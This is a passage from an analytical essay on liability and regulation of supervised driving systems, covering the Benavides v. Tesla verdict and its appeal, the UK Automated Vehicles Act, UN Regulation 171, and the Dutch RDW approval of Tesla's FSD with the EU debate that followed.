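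None of this excuses drivers in general. Some people will predictably drive home drunk from a bar with a large car park, and they are still to blame when they do. The bar's owner must separately explain why he arranged things so that it would keep happening. Communications of the ACM makes the suitably limited claim that the drivers in these crashes "were not exclusively to blame".

A company can also be responsible for a bad design even if that design didn't cause a particular death. Huang's hands had been off the wheel for about six seconds when he hit the barrier, so an alert after 15 seconds, or even ten, would not have sounded in time. Nobody can know whether stricter monitoring would have broken his habit of playing games on the way to work or whether he would have found a way round it. Either way, Tesla is responsible for how weakly it monitored its drivers in 2018, because it made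 that choice for every owner.

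## How the law divides liability between driver and maker

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a Tesla driver using Autopilot 67% responsible for a crash that killed a young woman, and Tesla 33% responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla* involved the same kind of shared responsibility as Walter Huang's death. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the driver's distraction was a significant factor, but the verdict also vindicated the plaintiffs' theory that the car was defective. The case shows that a court can treat the driver as fully in charge and still order the manufacturer to pay damages.

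### The driver answers first

American law treats the person supervising a Level 2 system as the driver. Both sides in *Benavides* accepted that the operator of such a car is in control of it and must obey the traffic laws.

Someone injured by the car would normally sue the driver for negligence. They have to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Courts compare the driver with a reasonably careful person, and make little allowance for how hard it is to keep concentrating. A driver whose attention lapses after the car has gone hours without a mistake is therefore probably negligent, even if it is doubtful whether she deserves moral blame. An attentive driver who had only half a second to react is probably not negligent.

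Carmakers tend to argue that the driver is fully responsible because the system requires constant human oversight, as Robertson (2024) describes in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*. She thinks their position is probably wrong as a description of American law, and also unfair. One of her reasons is the economic principle that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is the driver when the problem is a phone on the driver's lap, but the maker when it is a monitoring system that lets a million drivers look at their phones.

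Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to sue the maker. The jury in *Benavides* valued the harm at $129 million, and very few drivers have enough money or insurance to pay that.

### What a claim against the maker has to prove

Most claims against a maker rest on strict liability. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Only two of the plaintiffs' four original claims in *Benavides* reached the jury.

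| Claim | What the plaintiffs had to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This particular car differed from Tesla's design | The judge dismissed it |
| Design defect | The design itself was not reasonably safe | The jury found Tesla liable |
| Failure to warn | Tesla gave inadequate warnings of a danger that was not obvious | The jury found Tesla liable |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Tesla owed them a duty of care over what it said about the car | The judge dismissed it |

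Florida courts have two tests for a defective design, both described in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Both tests use the state of the art at the time the maker built the car, not at the time of the crash.

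A maker can't defeat a product liability claim just by showing that an attentive driver would have been safe. Product law makes the maker consider how ordinary drivers behave, and looking away is a foreseeable way to use a supervised system. Negligence law still holds the driver to the standard of an attentive driver, so a court can find both liable without contradicting itself. Neither kind of claim requires working out how safely the car would drive if nobody corrected it.

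A maker has no duty to warn of obvious or known dangers. The Chamber thinks this rule should have ended the warning claim, since everyone knows that running a stop sign while looking for a phone can kill someone. The judge accepted that the owner's manual seemed clear, but the plaintiffs also argued that its warnings were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports. The manual was on the car's touchscreen, and the parties disagreed about whether the driver had ever read it.

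The misrepresentation claim failed because the judge held that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty on which such a claim could rest, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB. The victims had been standing beside a road and had not bought anything from Tesla. Owners are better placed to sue, and Robertson encourages them to bring fraud and warranty claims when a maker exaggerates what its system can do, because these claims can cost the maker money before anyone gets hurt.

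### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road that ends at a T-junction. Off the highway, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

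The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew stopping at signs was his job and that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, but he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

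In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver and argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. One of the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Another, the engineering professor Missy Cummings, admitted that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have used his phone without Autopilot.

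The plaintiffs replied that a better design would have kept Autopilot from being involved at all. They identified three defects, and the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

The plaintiffs' weakest claim was that the car should have braked for a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road. One of their experts never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have come on, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. The Chamber adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake needlessly and may be hit from behind. That risk is real, and it was greater with the sensors of 2019.

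The complaint about where Autopilot could be used is stronger. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. General Motors had sold Super Cruise with a location restriction, and with a camera that monitored the driver, since 2017, although the Chamber says that such restrictions were not industry custom in 2019. Tesla's car could evidently distinguish a highway from a country road, since it applied the 45 mph limit only off the highway. However, an expert for the plaintiffs conceded that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from speeding.

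Driver monitoring was probably the plaintiffs' best point. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the journey that ended in the crash, the car had already locked him out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

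According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, one of the plaintiffs' experts thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, and it partly is, because people also drop phones while driving by hand, and other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. But someone who has to steer along a dark road has an immediate reason not to reach for the floor. McGee also told the police that he had been using cruise control when he looked down. A jury could reasonably find that a longer lockout would more likely than not have prevented the crash, though I would not expect every jury to.

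### From $129 million to $243 million

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage. Under this rule, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation in a case over a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts for each plaintiff.

| | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
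|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the harm | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant at the trial. The jury still had to estimate his share of the fault to work out Tesla's.

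The jury had no formula for setting the 33%, and a different jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million. Because the figure is a judgement about one crash, it does not measure how often Autopilot makes mistakes or how many of them drivers miss.

The same percentages can have a very different result when the driver sues. Most states bar a claim by someone who bears most of the fault. If McGee had suffered $10 million of harm himself and a jury had found him 67% at fault, he would have received nothing in those states and $3.3 million in a state without that bar. Marquette University Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A maker may therefore pay nothing for many deaths in which a jury would find its design partly at fault, which weakens the financial pressure to improve the design.

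### What the appeal could change

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

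The punitive damages are easier to challenge than the finding of liability, because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla can't have been that culpable because it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and bore less of the fault than the driver.

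The foundation's point about standards is weaker than it looks, because it relies partly on SAE International's standards, and SAE's definition of Level 2 is not a safety standard and does not require driver monitoring. Its point about precedent is stronger. In *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from the 2019 crash in Delray Beach, a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that the family could not seek punitive damages, and federal courts normally have to follow such rulings on state law. The trial judge had found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). The plaintiffs' best answer may be that Tesla had a record of McGee's misuse, including 23 lockouts, before he killed anyone.

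Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, so the $200 million award fell well below it. The Chamber says she should have used Tesla's $42.6 million share. Otherwise, it argues, a company that was 1% responsible for $1 million of harm could face $3 million in punitive damages on top of its $10,000 share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages here to its share of the compensation.

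| If the appeals court decides that | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The whole verdict stands | $242.6 million |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages can't exceed Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| Tesla owes no punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Tesla is not liable | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla says evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data prejudiced the jury. The jury heard, for instance, about Musk's predictions for self-driving cars, although McGee did not think Musk's claims had influenced his decision to buy the car.

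### Whether the verdict taxes innovation

The Chamber's broader objection is that the verdict works as an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs said this car needed location limits and a camera on the driver because it had Autopilot, and nobody says every car needs them. A maker could therefore reduce its legal risk by selling a car without driver assistance, even if the assistance would have saved lives.

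A new feature can reasonably bring new duties, just as a hotel that adds a swimming pool may need a lifeguard. Automatic steering makes it easier for drivers to look away, so its maker has more reason than the maker of an ordinary car to check that they are watching the road. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

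Both sides have a financial interest in their answer, and which side is right depends on the feature. If large verdicts discouraged makers from fitting automatic emergency braking, more people would probably die. The safety benefit of automatic steering is much less certain, so a verdict that pushed makers to keep the braking and monitor the steering more strictly would reduce safety only slightly.

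*Benavides* may also prove unusual. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, and it settled with Huang's family just before trial. A 2026 settlement ended a case over a pedestrian killed in 2023 by a Tesla in FSD mode. Settlements leave no finding of fault, so they offer a future jury almost no guidance on how to divide responsibility for a crash involving FSD.

### Criminal cases against the person supervising

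Prosecutors have charged the human supervisor after at least two fatal crashes. In one of them, in Tempe, the Uber operator had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

The other was Kevin Aziz Riad, a Tesla owner who allegedly had Autopilot on when his car ran a red light in California and hit a Honda Civic. As Robertson recounts, the crash killed Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were on their first date. Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation.

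The makers may still have been responsible despite these outcomes. A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed an offence and doesn't divide the fault by percentage, so a driver can be guilty of a crime in a crash for which a civil jury would make the manufacturer pay a third of the damages. The NTSB criticised Uber's safeguards, so the decision not to charge the company doesn't show that they were adequate. Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it is much easier to prove what one person was doing with a phone than that a company's design decisions were criminal.

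### The British line between driver and company

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws a clear legal line between supervised systems and self-driving cars. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to keep watch does not qualify, even if the driver rarely has to intervene.

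Once the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The person who could take control, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity does not cover duties such as insuring the car, and it ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. Someone watching a film when their car runs a red light would be guilty of the offence in a supervised car, but not in an authorised car that was driving itself.

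The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had recommended this approach in a joint report in 2022, drawing on research into how hard people find passive monitoring. If a car is safe only because somebody is ready to correct it at any moment, calling it self-driving would invite that person to stop watching. If nobody has to watch, it would be unfair to punish the person in the seat for missing something. The commissions thought a user-in-charge could be expected to respond to a clear request from the car, but not to notice a hazard unprompted.

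The line is easy to understand, but it lets a maker whose system is nearly good enough to drive unsupervised keep telling drivers to supervise it, and so leave them responsible for its driving. The Act doesn't stop an injured person from suing over a defective product, but that person then faces the same kinds of arguments about defects and causes as the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

### Proposals for supervised systems

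William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman call the range between ordinary driving and full automation the "awkward middle". They would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer liable for its mistakes. If a car ran a red light while the computer was responsible for the driving, the victim could point to that violation instead of hiring experts to find a defect in the software. Koopman's ten-second rule would determine when responsibility passes back to the human.

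This would help the attentive driver who had only half a second to react. But a maker could respond by sounding alerts whenever the software was slightly unsure, to start the ten-second clock as often as possible. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A court would have to disregard alerts that a reasonable driver couldn't tell from false alarms.

In April 2026 Koopman proposed a rule aimed more directly at inattention. If a driver's non-malicious inattention caused a crash, the law would presume the product was defective. Huang's game and McGee's dropped phone would probably count as non-malicious, but hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the monitoring presumably would not.

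The main argument for a presumption is that the maker has the evidence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had denied having. Tesla notes that the judge rejected the accusation that it had hidden or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Even so, an injured person with less money might never have obtained the data.

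The objection is that some inattentive drivers would have crashed anyway. If 40 of every 100 crashes with an inattentive supervisor would also have happened without the system, a rule that made the maker pay for all 100 would charge it for 40 that its product did not cause. The proposal is easier to defend if the maker can escape liability by proving that its monitoring was adequate or that the system made no difference. That would shift the burden of proof to the maker without making it liable for every crash involving a distracted driver. Drivers would still have reason to pay attention, since they could be hurt, prosecuted or held liable for their own share.

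Some Florida politicians want to move the law the other way by limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that a state senator, Tom Leek, introduced a bill to do this. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he could introduce it again. Such a limit would make makers' costs more certain, but it would also leave more of the loss with people like Angulo, who was standing beside a parked car and had no say in how Tesla monitored its drivers.

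## Approving the system and controlling what its maker may say

A European vehicle authority has to judge a supervised system before ordinary owners have used it, whereas the jury in *Benavides* judged a single crash six years after it happened. In the European Union, a carmaker can sell a model only after a member state's authority has checked it against the rules and issued a type approval. The main rules for supervised systems are in UN Regulation No. 171, which calls them Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS).

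### What UN Regulation No. 171 expects of the driver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* came into force in September 2024. It classes driver control assistance systems (DCAS) as Level 2, so the driver stays responsible whatever the car does.

The verbs in the regulation have fixed meanings. If the system "shall" do something, it must do it in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, it may sometimes fail, because circumstances can make success impossible. If it "shall be designed to" do something, the authority mainly checks the design. A system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid it or make it less severe. When the system starts a manoeuvre by itself, it "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. A car can therefore comply with the regulation and still occasionally break a traffic rule.

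UNECE explains that full compliance with traffic rules is not achievable because the rules are too complex and differ too much between countries, and that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". In the next paragraph, it warns that drivers are more likely to trust a system and supervise it less as the system improves. UNECE therefore relies on the driver's attention while expecting it to decline. Drivers could still compensate, since a better system leaves fewer errors to correct. But whether they catch enough of those errors is a question of fact, and the word "deemed" shows only that UNECE assumed they do.

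Monitoring the driver is the regulation's main protection against over-reliance. The table shows the deadlines by which the car must react when a driver looks away and does not look back.

| Seconds after the driver looks away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | Prompt the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeat the prompt more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
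| 18 | Start bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 metres in the 5 seconds before the first prompt is due. The Ford system involved in the San Antonio crash has the same limit. The UN regulation is stricter than Ford's design in one respect, because it requires the maker to have some strategy for repeated short glances away. It suggests requiring a longer look at the road afterwards, but sets no limit on total time looking away like Euro NCAP's 10 seconds in 30. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

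The regulation also requires the system's actions to remain controllable given the driver's reaction time, so that the driver can safely intervene at any time. A sudden swerve that gave an attentive driver only half a second to respond would presumably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a car that fails to brake for a red light, since the system has taken no action for the driver to control.

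### The exemptions Tesla asked for

FSD did not fit these rules. Tesla told regulators that its software learns to drive by imitating people, which makes it incompatible with regulations written for systems that follow fixed rules. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which lets an authority approve new technology that existing rules don't yet fully cover if the maker shows at least an equivalent level of safety.

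Tesla requested five exemptions from the version of the UN regulation then in force:

- On highways, FSD would start manoeuvres by itself and not ask for hands on the wheel, provided the camera could see the driver.
- It would do the same on all other roads.
- It would start manoeuvres whatever state the driver appeared to be in, even during a warning about inattention.
- It would corner harder than the regulation permits.
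- It would sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

The third request is the hardest to reconcile with a system that depends on its driver. The UN regulation forbids a car to start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver, presumably because that is when the driver is most likely to miss an error. Tesla replied with data from 513 million lane changes in North America. The monitoring had warned the driver in the previous 7 seconds in only 2.5% of them, which Tesla took as evidence of high attentiveness. But that is still about 13 million lane changes soon after a warning, and the count leaves out any inattention that the monitoring missed.

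There is a reasonable argument for some exemption. If a car's lane is ending, merging may be safer than stopping, and an inattentive driver is poorly prepared to handle the situation. An exemption limited to manoeuvres that the car can't safely postpone would cover such cases.

Whether Tesla's evidence on speeding shows that FSD is "equivalent" depends on what FSD is compared with. The company took 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases FSD went no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. But the natural comparison for an exemption is a system that obeys the rule, and Tesla's samples don't show that speeding with the traffic is as safe as keeping to the limit. It isn't obvious which is safer, because driving much more slowly than everyone else can also cause crashes.

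### What the Dutch tests could show

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of work. According to Electrek (2026), the programme included over 4,500 test scenarios on closed tracks, more than 13,000 rides with customers, and documents covering over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after questions in parliament, describes the authority's own work. RDW staff tested for more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe.

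The RDW compared the most recent Teslas without FSD to test vehicles with FSD that had driven in Europe. Much of the data came from Tesla, but the RDW checked how it was collected and had its own experts review the statistics. This supports the RDW's denial, reported by NL Times, that Tesla had misled it with disputed American figures.

The baseline is good because comparing new Teslas with new Teslas avoids the main fault of the nine-times figure. The other group is the weakness, because people driving test vehicles know they are in a test and haven't spent a year commuting with the system. Their record is therefore closer to the system's safety with an attentive driver than with ordinary drivers.

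The 1.8 million km of driving is also too little to show much about serious crashes. Hand-driven Teslas in Europe have roughly one major collision every 6 million km, which would mean an average of 0.3 over that distance. If FSD had tripled the risk, there would still have been about a 40% chance of seeing none. Similarly, even 1,000 test runs without a failure would rule out only a failure rate above about one in 330 runs. The RDW's conclusion must therefore rest mainly on more frequent events, such as hard braking, and on whether the car did what the rules require. These are sensible things to examine, but the RDW has not published the results, because makers share commercially sensitive information with it during an approval.

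### Two claims from the regulator

In April, the RDW said that using FSD correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety". The word "correctly" limits the claim to drivers who supervise as instructed, but a regulator most needs to worry about the ones who don't. The RDW reasoned that the system supports the driver, so the natural baseline is the same driver without the system.

By June the RDW was making a more general claim, that the proper use of driver assistance *systems* contributes to safety. Few people would dispute this, because driver assistance can include automatic emergency braking. But that isn't evidence for FSD, since a Tesla without FSD has emergency braking too.

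The RDW also weakened its other claim. In April it said FSD was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June it called FSD "at least as safe". This compares FSD with other supervised systems, not with driving by hand, so it could be true even if all of these systems made driving more dangerous. One of the systems already approved in Europe is Ford's BlueCruise, whose driver monitoring the NTSB criticised after the two fatal crashes in 2024.

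Strict monitoring can't establish the claim by itself, either, because it affects only the share of errors that drivers miss. In an invented example, a motorway system makes a dangerous error every 50,000 km and its drivers miss one in 20, so they crash once every million km. A system that also handles city junctions might make an error every 5,000 km, and its better-monitored drivers might miss only one in 100. They would crash once every 500,000 km, or twice as often. The RDW would therefore need to compare error rates as well as monitoring, on similar roads. Most earlier European systems did not make turns by themselves, so driving by hand is the more useful baseline on city streets.

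### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, sent the RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) disputed the claim of a positive contribution, citing 2024 research by the IIHS and its sister institute that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The RDW addressed its June explanation to the Dutch parliament rather than to ETSC, but that explanation and the April one together cover some of the same issues.

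| What ETSC wanted to know | What the RDW has explained |
|---|---|
| What benefit does FSD add to the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires? | It compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas without FSD, but gave no results |
| How does the car know that a driver's hands are free to take over, for instance if they are holding a phone? | Sensors check the driver's eyes and hands, with no details about phones |
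| Did the tests cover other EU countries? | The data came from Europe, with no breakdown by country |
| Did the RDW deal with the faults under investigation in the United States? | European and American software are not comparable |
| How does the RDW follow the system's safety in use? | Tesla reports every month instead of every year |
| How did it assess over-reliance after weeks or months of use? | The car monitors the driver continuously and strictly |

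The RDW's answer that the American software is a different version is only partly convincing, because different versions can share a weakness. The sun can blind a camera in Utrecht as well as in Arizona, for example. The answer also weakens Tesla's application, which relied heavily on North American crash rates. A difference large enough to make American faults irrelevant would also make those crash rates weak evidence.

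Monthly reporting is a better answer, because the effect of long use on attention can be seen only in owners. In June the RDW said there had been no "relevant incidents" on Dutch roads, but what that means depends on how it defines the term. Under the UN regulation, a safety-critical occurrence is a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, or sets off an airbag or similar device, while the system is in "on" mode. If the RDW used that definition, it might not have counted a crash in which the driver switched the system off a second before impact, although Tesla's American statistics would. The RDW could clear this up by publishing its definition along with the monthly numbers of collisions, warnings and lock-outs. If it also sorted them by how long each owner had been using FSD, it would answer ETSC's question about over-reliance better than any track test could.

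In June, ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026) urged transport ministers across the EU not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered ETSC's questions. It noted that Dutch drivers had filmed the system crossing solid lane lines, and that Europe has no independent body like the NTSB to investigate crashes. ETSC said it did not oppose the technology in principle. Belgium and Denmark had recognised the approval two days earlier, although the Danish motoring association FDM reported a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026).

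### Ten per cent over the limit

FSD's ability to speed worried governments more than any other feature. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by a chosen percentage, up to 50%. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's Transport Administration, in a letter obtained by Reuters, wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed this ability. France had similar doubts.

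Germany negotiated a compromise. On 6 October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla would cap the offset at 10%, and promised to push for quick approval throughout Europe. The RDW approved the change on 3 November. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the offset now also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. The RDW called these "minor changes" and kept the approval's conditions unchanged.

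The change matters for pedestrians. Suppose a child steps into the road in a 30 km/h zone, the car doesn't react, and the driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds. At 30 km/h, the car stops in about 17 metres. At 45 km/h, the old maximum, it would reach that point before the driver touched the brake. At 33 km/h, the new maximum, it would still be moving at about 20 km/h there. The cap removes most of the added danger, but driving 3 km/h over the limit can still mean the car hits a child it would otherwise have missed.

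ETSC thinks that even a 10% offset breaks the UN regulation, which forbids a system to let the driver set a "default offset" above the detected limit. Tesla could reply that a setting that disappears at every start is no longer a default. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), ETSC answers that the driver can still choose it for the whole journey. ETSC's argument is stronger, because the obvious purpose of the rule is to stop the car from helping its driver to speed. The RDW describes the offset as a margin for when safety and traffic flow require it, which would justify an occasional exception but not a percentage that applies for an entire trip.

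A lower cap also can't help when the car gets the limit wrong. In July the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD on 29 stretches of road in Brussels with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of them, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. If a car mistakes a 30 km/h limit for 50 km/h, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h. The test was small, and a campaigning group ran it before the cap was introduced, so it can't give a rate for today's software. The RDW could easily measure this and publish the results.

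On 16 November the RDW approved further changes. The car now warns inattentive drivers earlier during manoeuvres and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

### Italy's hands-on rule and the vote in Brussels

Italy recognised the Dutch approval on 19 November, becoming the twelfth EU country to allow the system, counting the Netherlands. But its transport ministry said hands-free driving remains illegal there. Drivers in Italy must therefore hold the wheel in situations, such as roundabouts, where Dutch drivers of the same model may let go.

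Italy's position is close to the planned next version of the UN regulation. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) explains that this version allows hands-free driving combined with manoeuvres that the car starts itself, but only on motorways and similar roads. In towns and on country roads, the car may start manoeuvres only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. The new version applies in the EU from January 2027, and according to SicurAUTO.it, Mercedes-Benz has designed a system to meet it without any exemption. Much of the dispute over Tesla's exemption is therefore about whether drivers in towns may take their hands off the wheel. Research reviewed by the IIHS supports the Italian rule, because it found that drivers respond faster when their hands are already on the wheel. Comparing how often drivers look away under the Dutch and Italian rules could also provide useful evidence, though the two countries'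 roads differ in many other ways.

The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where member states decide whether an exemption should apply throughout the EU, lists a "possible vote" on FSD on its agenda for 15 December 2026. Its June and October meetings ended without a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and thinks the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

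France made approval more likely on 4 December, when its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). In July he had considered the safety guarantees insufficient. French officials then tested two cars that Tesla supplied, and the company made changes. But Lautier notes in *Tesla FSD* that the minister disclosed neither the test protocol nor the changes made at France's request, so nobody outside the ministry can check whether his change of mind was well founded.

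If the committee rejects the proposal, the Netherlands has six months to withdraw its approval, and the national approvals based on it lapse too. If the committee accepts it, the Commission must have the UN regulation adapted to accommodate the system. An exemption for one company could then become the rule for its competitors, which is ETSC's best argument for a public process. A closed committee may be adequate for a small exception, such as BlueCruise on certain motorways, but by September more than 70,000 drivers in five countries were already using Tesla's system on almost every kind of road.

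### Approval before sale, or investigation after it

No American authority approves a supervised system before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that its cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates if problems appear later. Tesla can therefore send new versions of FSD directly to American owners, whereas in Europe an authority examines each update first and can refuse it.

European pre-approval can prevent harm that the American approach discovers only from crashes. An official can object to the 50% offset, for example, before anyone is hurt. But pre-approval is poorly suited to finding rare errors or complacency, which appear only after many people have driven a long way. The United States is better at finding these, because makers must report certain crashes and the NTSB can spend two years reconstructing one. ETSC wants a European agency to investigate crashes, and mandatory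 public reporting like NHTSA's. A country with both systems would avoid the worst gap in each.

### Choosing the easier rules

Tesla's application depends on FSD being a Level 2 system. The levels reflect what the maker intends, not what the technology can do, so a maker can choose which rules its car has to meet by declaring that a person must supervise.

Whether a car is approved as self-driving or supervised determines what its maker must prove. A self-driving car has to be safe without a driver's corrections, but the authority can accept imperfect driving from a supervised car because the driver is expected to correct it. A maker whose car handles whole city journeys can therefore avoid proving that it does so safely by itself if the car is approved as supervised. Tesla's robotaxis and its customers' cars may have to meet different standards while running nearly the same software.

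ETSC calls this range of systems a "grey zone". In January it asked why the UN's experts were expanding the rules for assisted driving while preparing rules for automated driving, in which the system takes responsibility.

Tesla can fairly argue that calling its car Level 2 is honest if the car still needs a driver, and that calling it self-driving would be dangerous. Some makers may also need experience with supervised cars before they can build better ones. Neither point justifies excusing the maker of a Level 2 car from showing how often the car makes mistakes. A regulator could accept the Level 2 declaration and still require more evidence as the system takes over more of the driving. If the car controls when it enters a junction, the maker could report critical interventions per kilometre on each type of road, and how many unsuspecting drivers corrected a staged error in time. The RDW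 would then have estimates of both the error rate and the share of errors that drivers fail to correct in time, instead of assuming that one makes up for the other.

### The name on the screen

Three days after the Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an RDW official had to explain that the system was driver assistance and not a self-driving car, despite its name, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). The UN regulation already forbids makers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation in their documentation. Its introduction adds that makers should not promote a system with terms that national authorities have found misleading.

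Germany's transport ministry considered the name misleading, and in October Tesla began calling the system Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites. The RDW's approval in November extended the new name to the car's display and manual. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot* notes that Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

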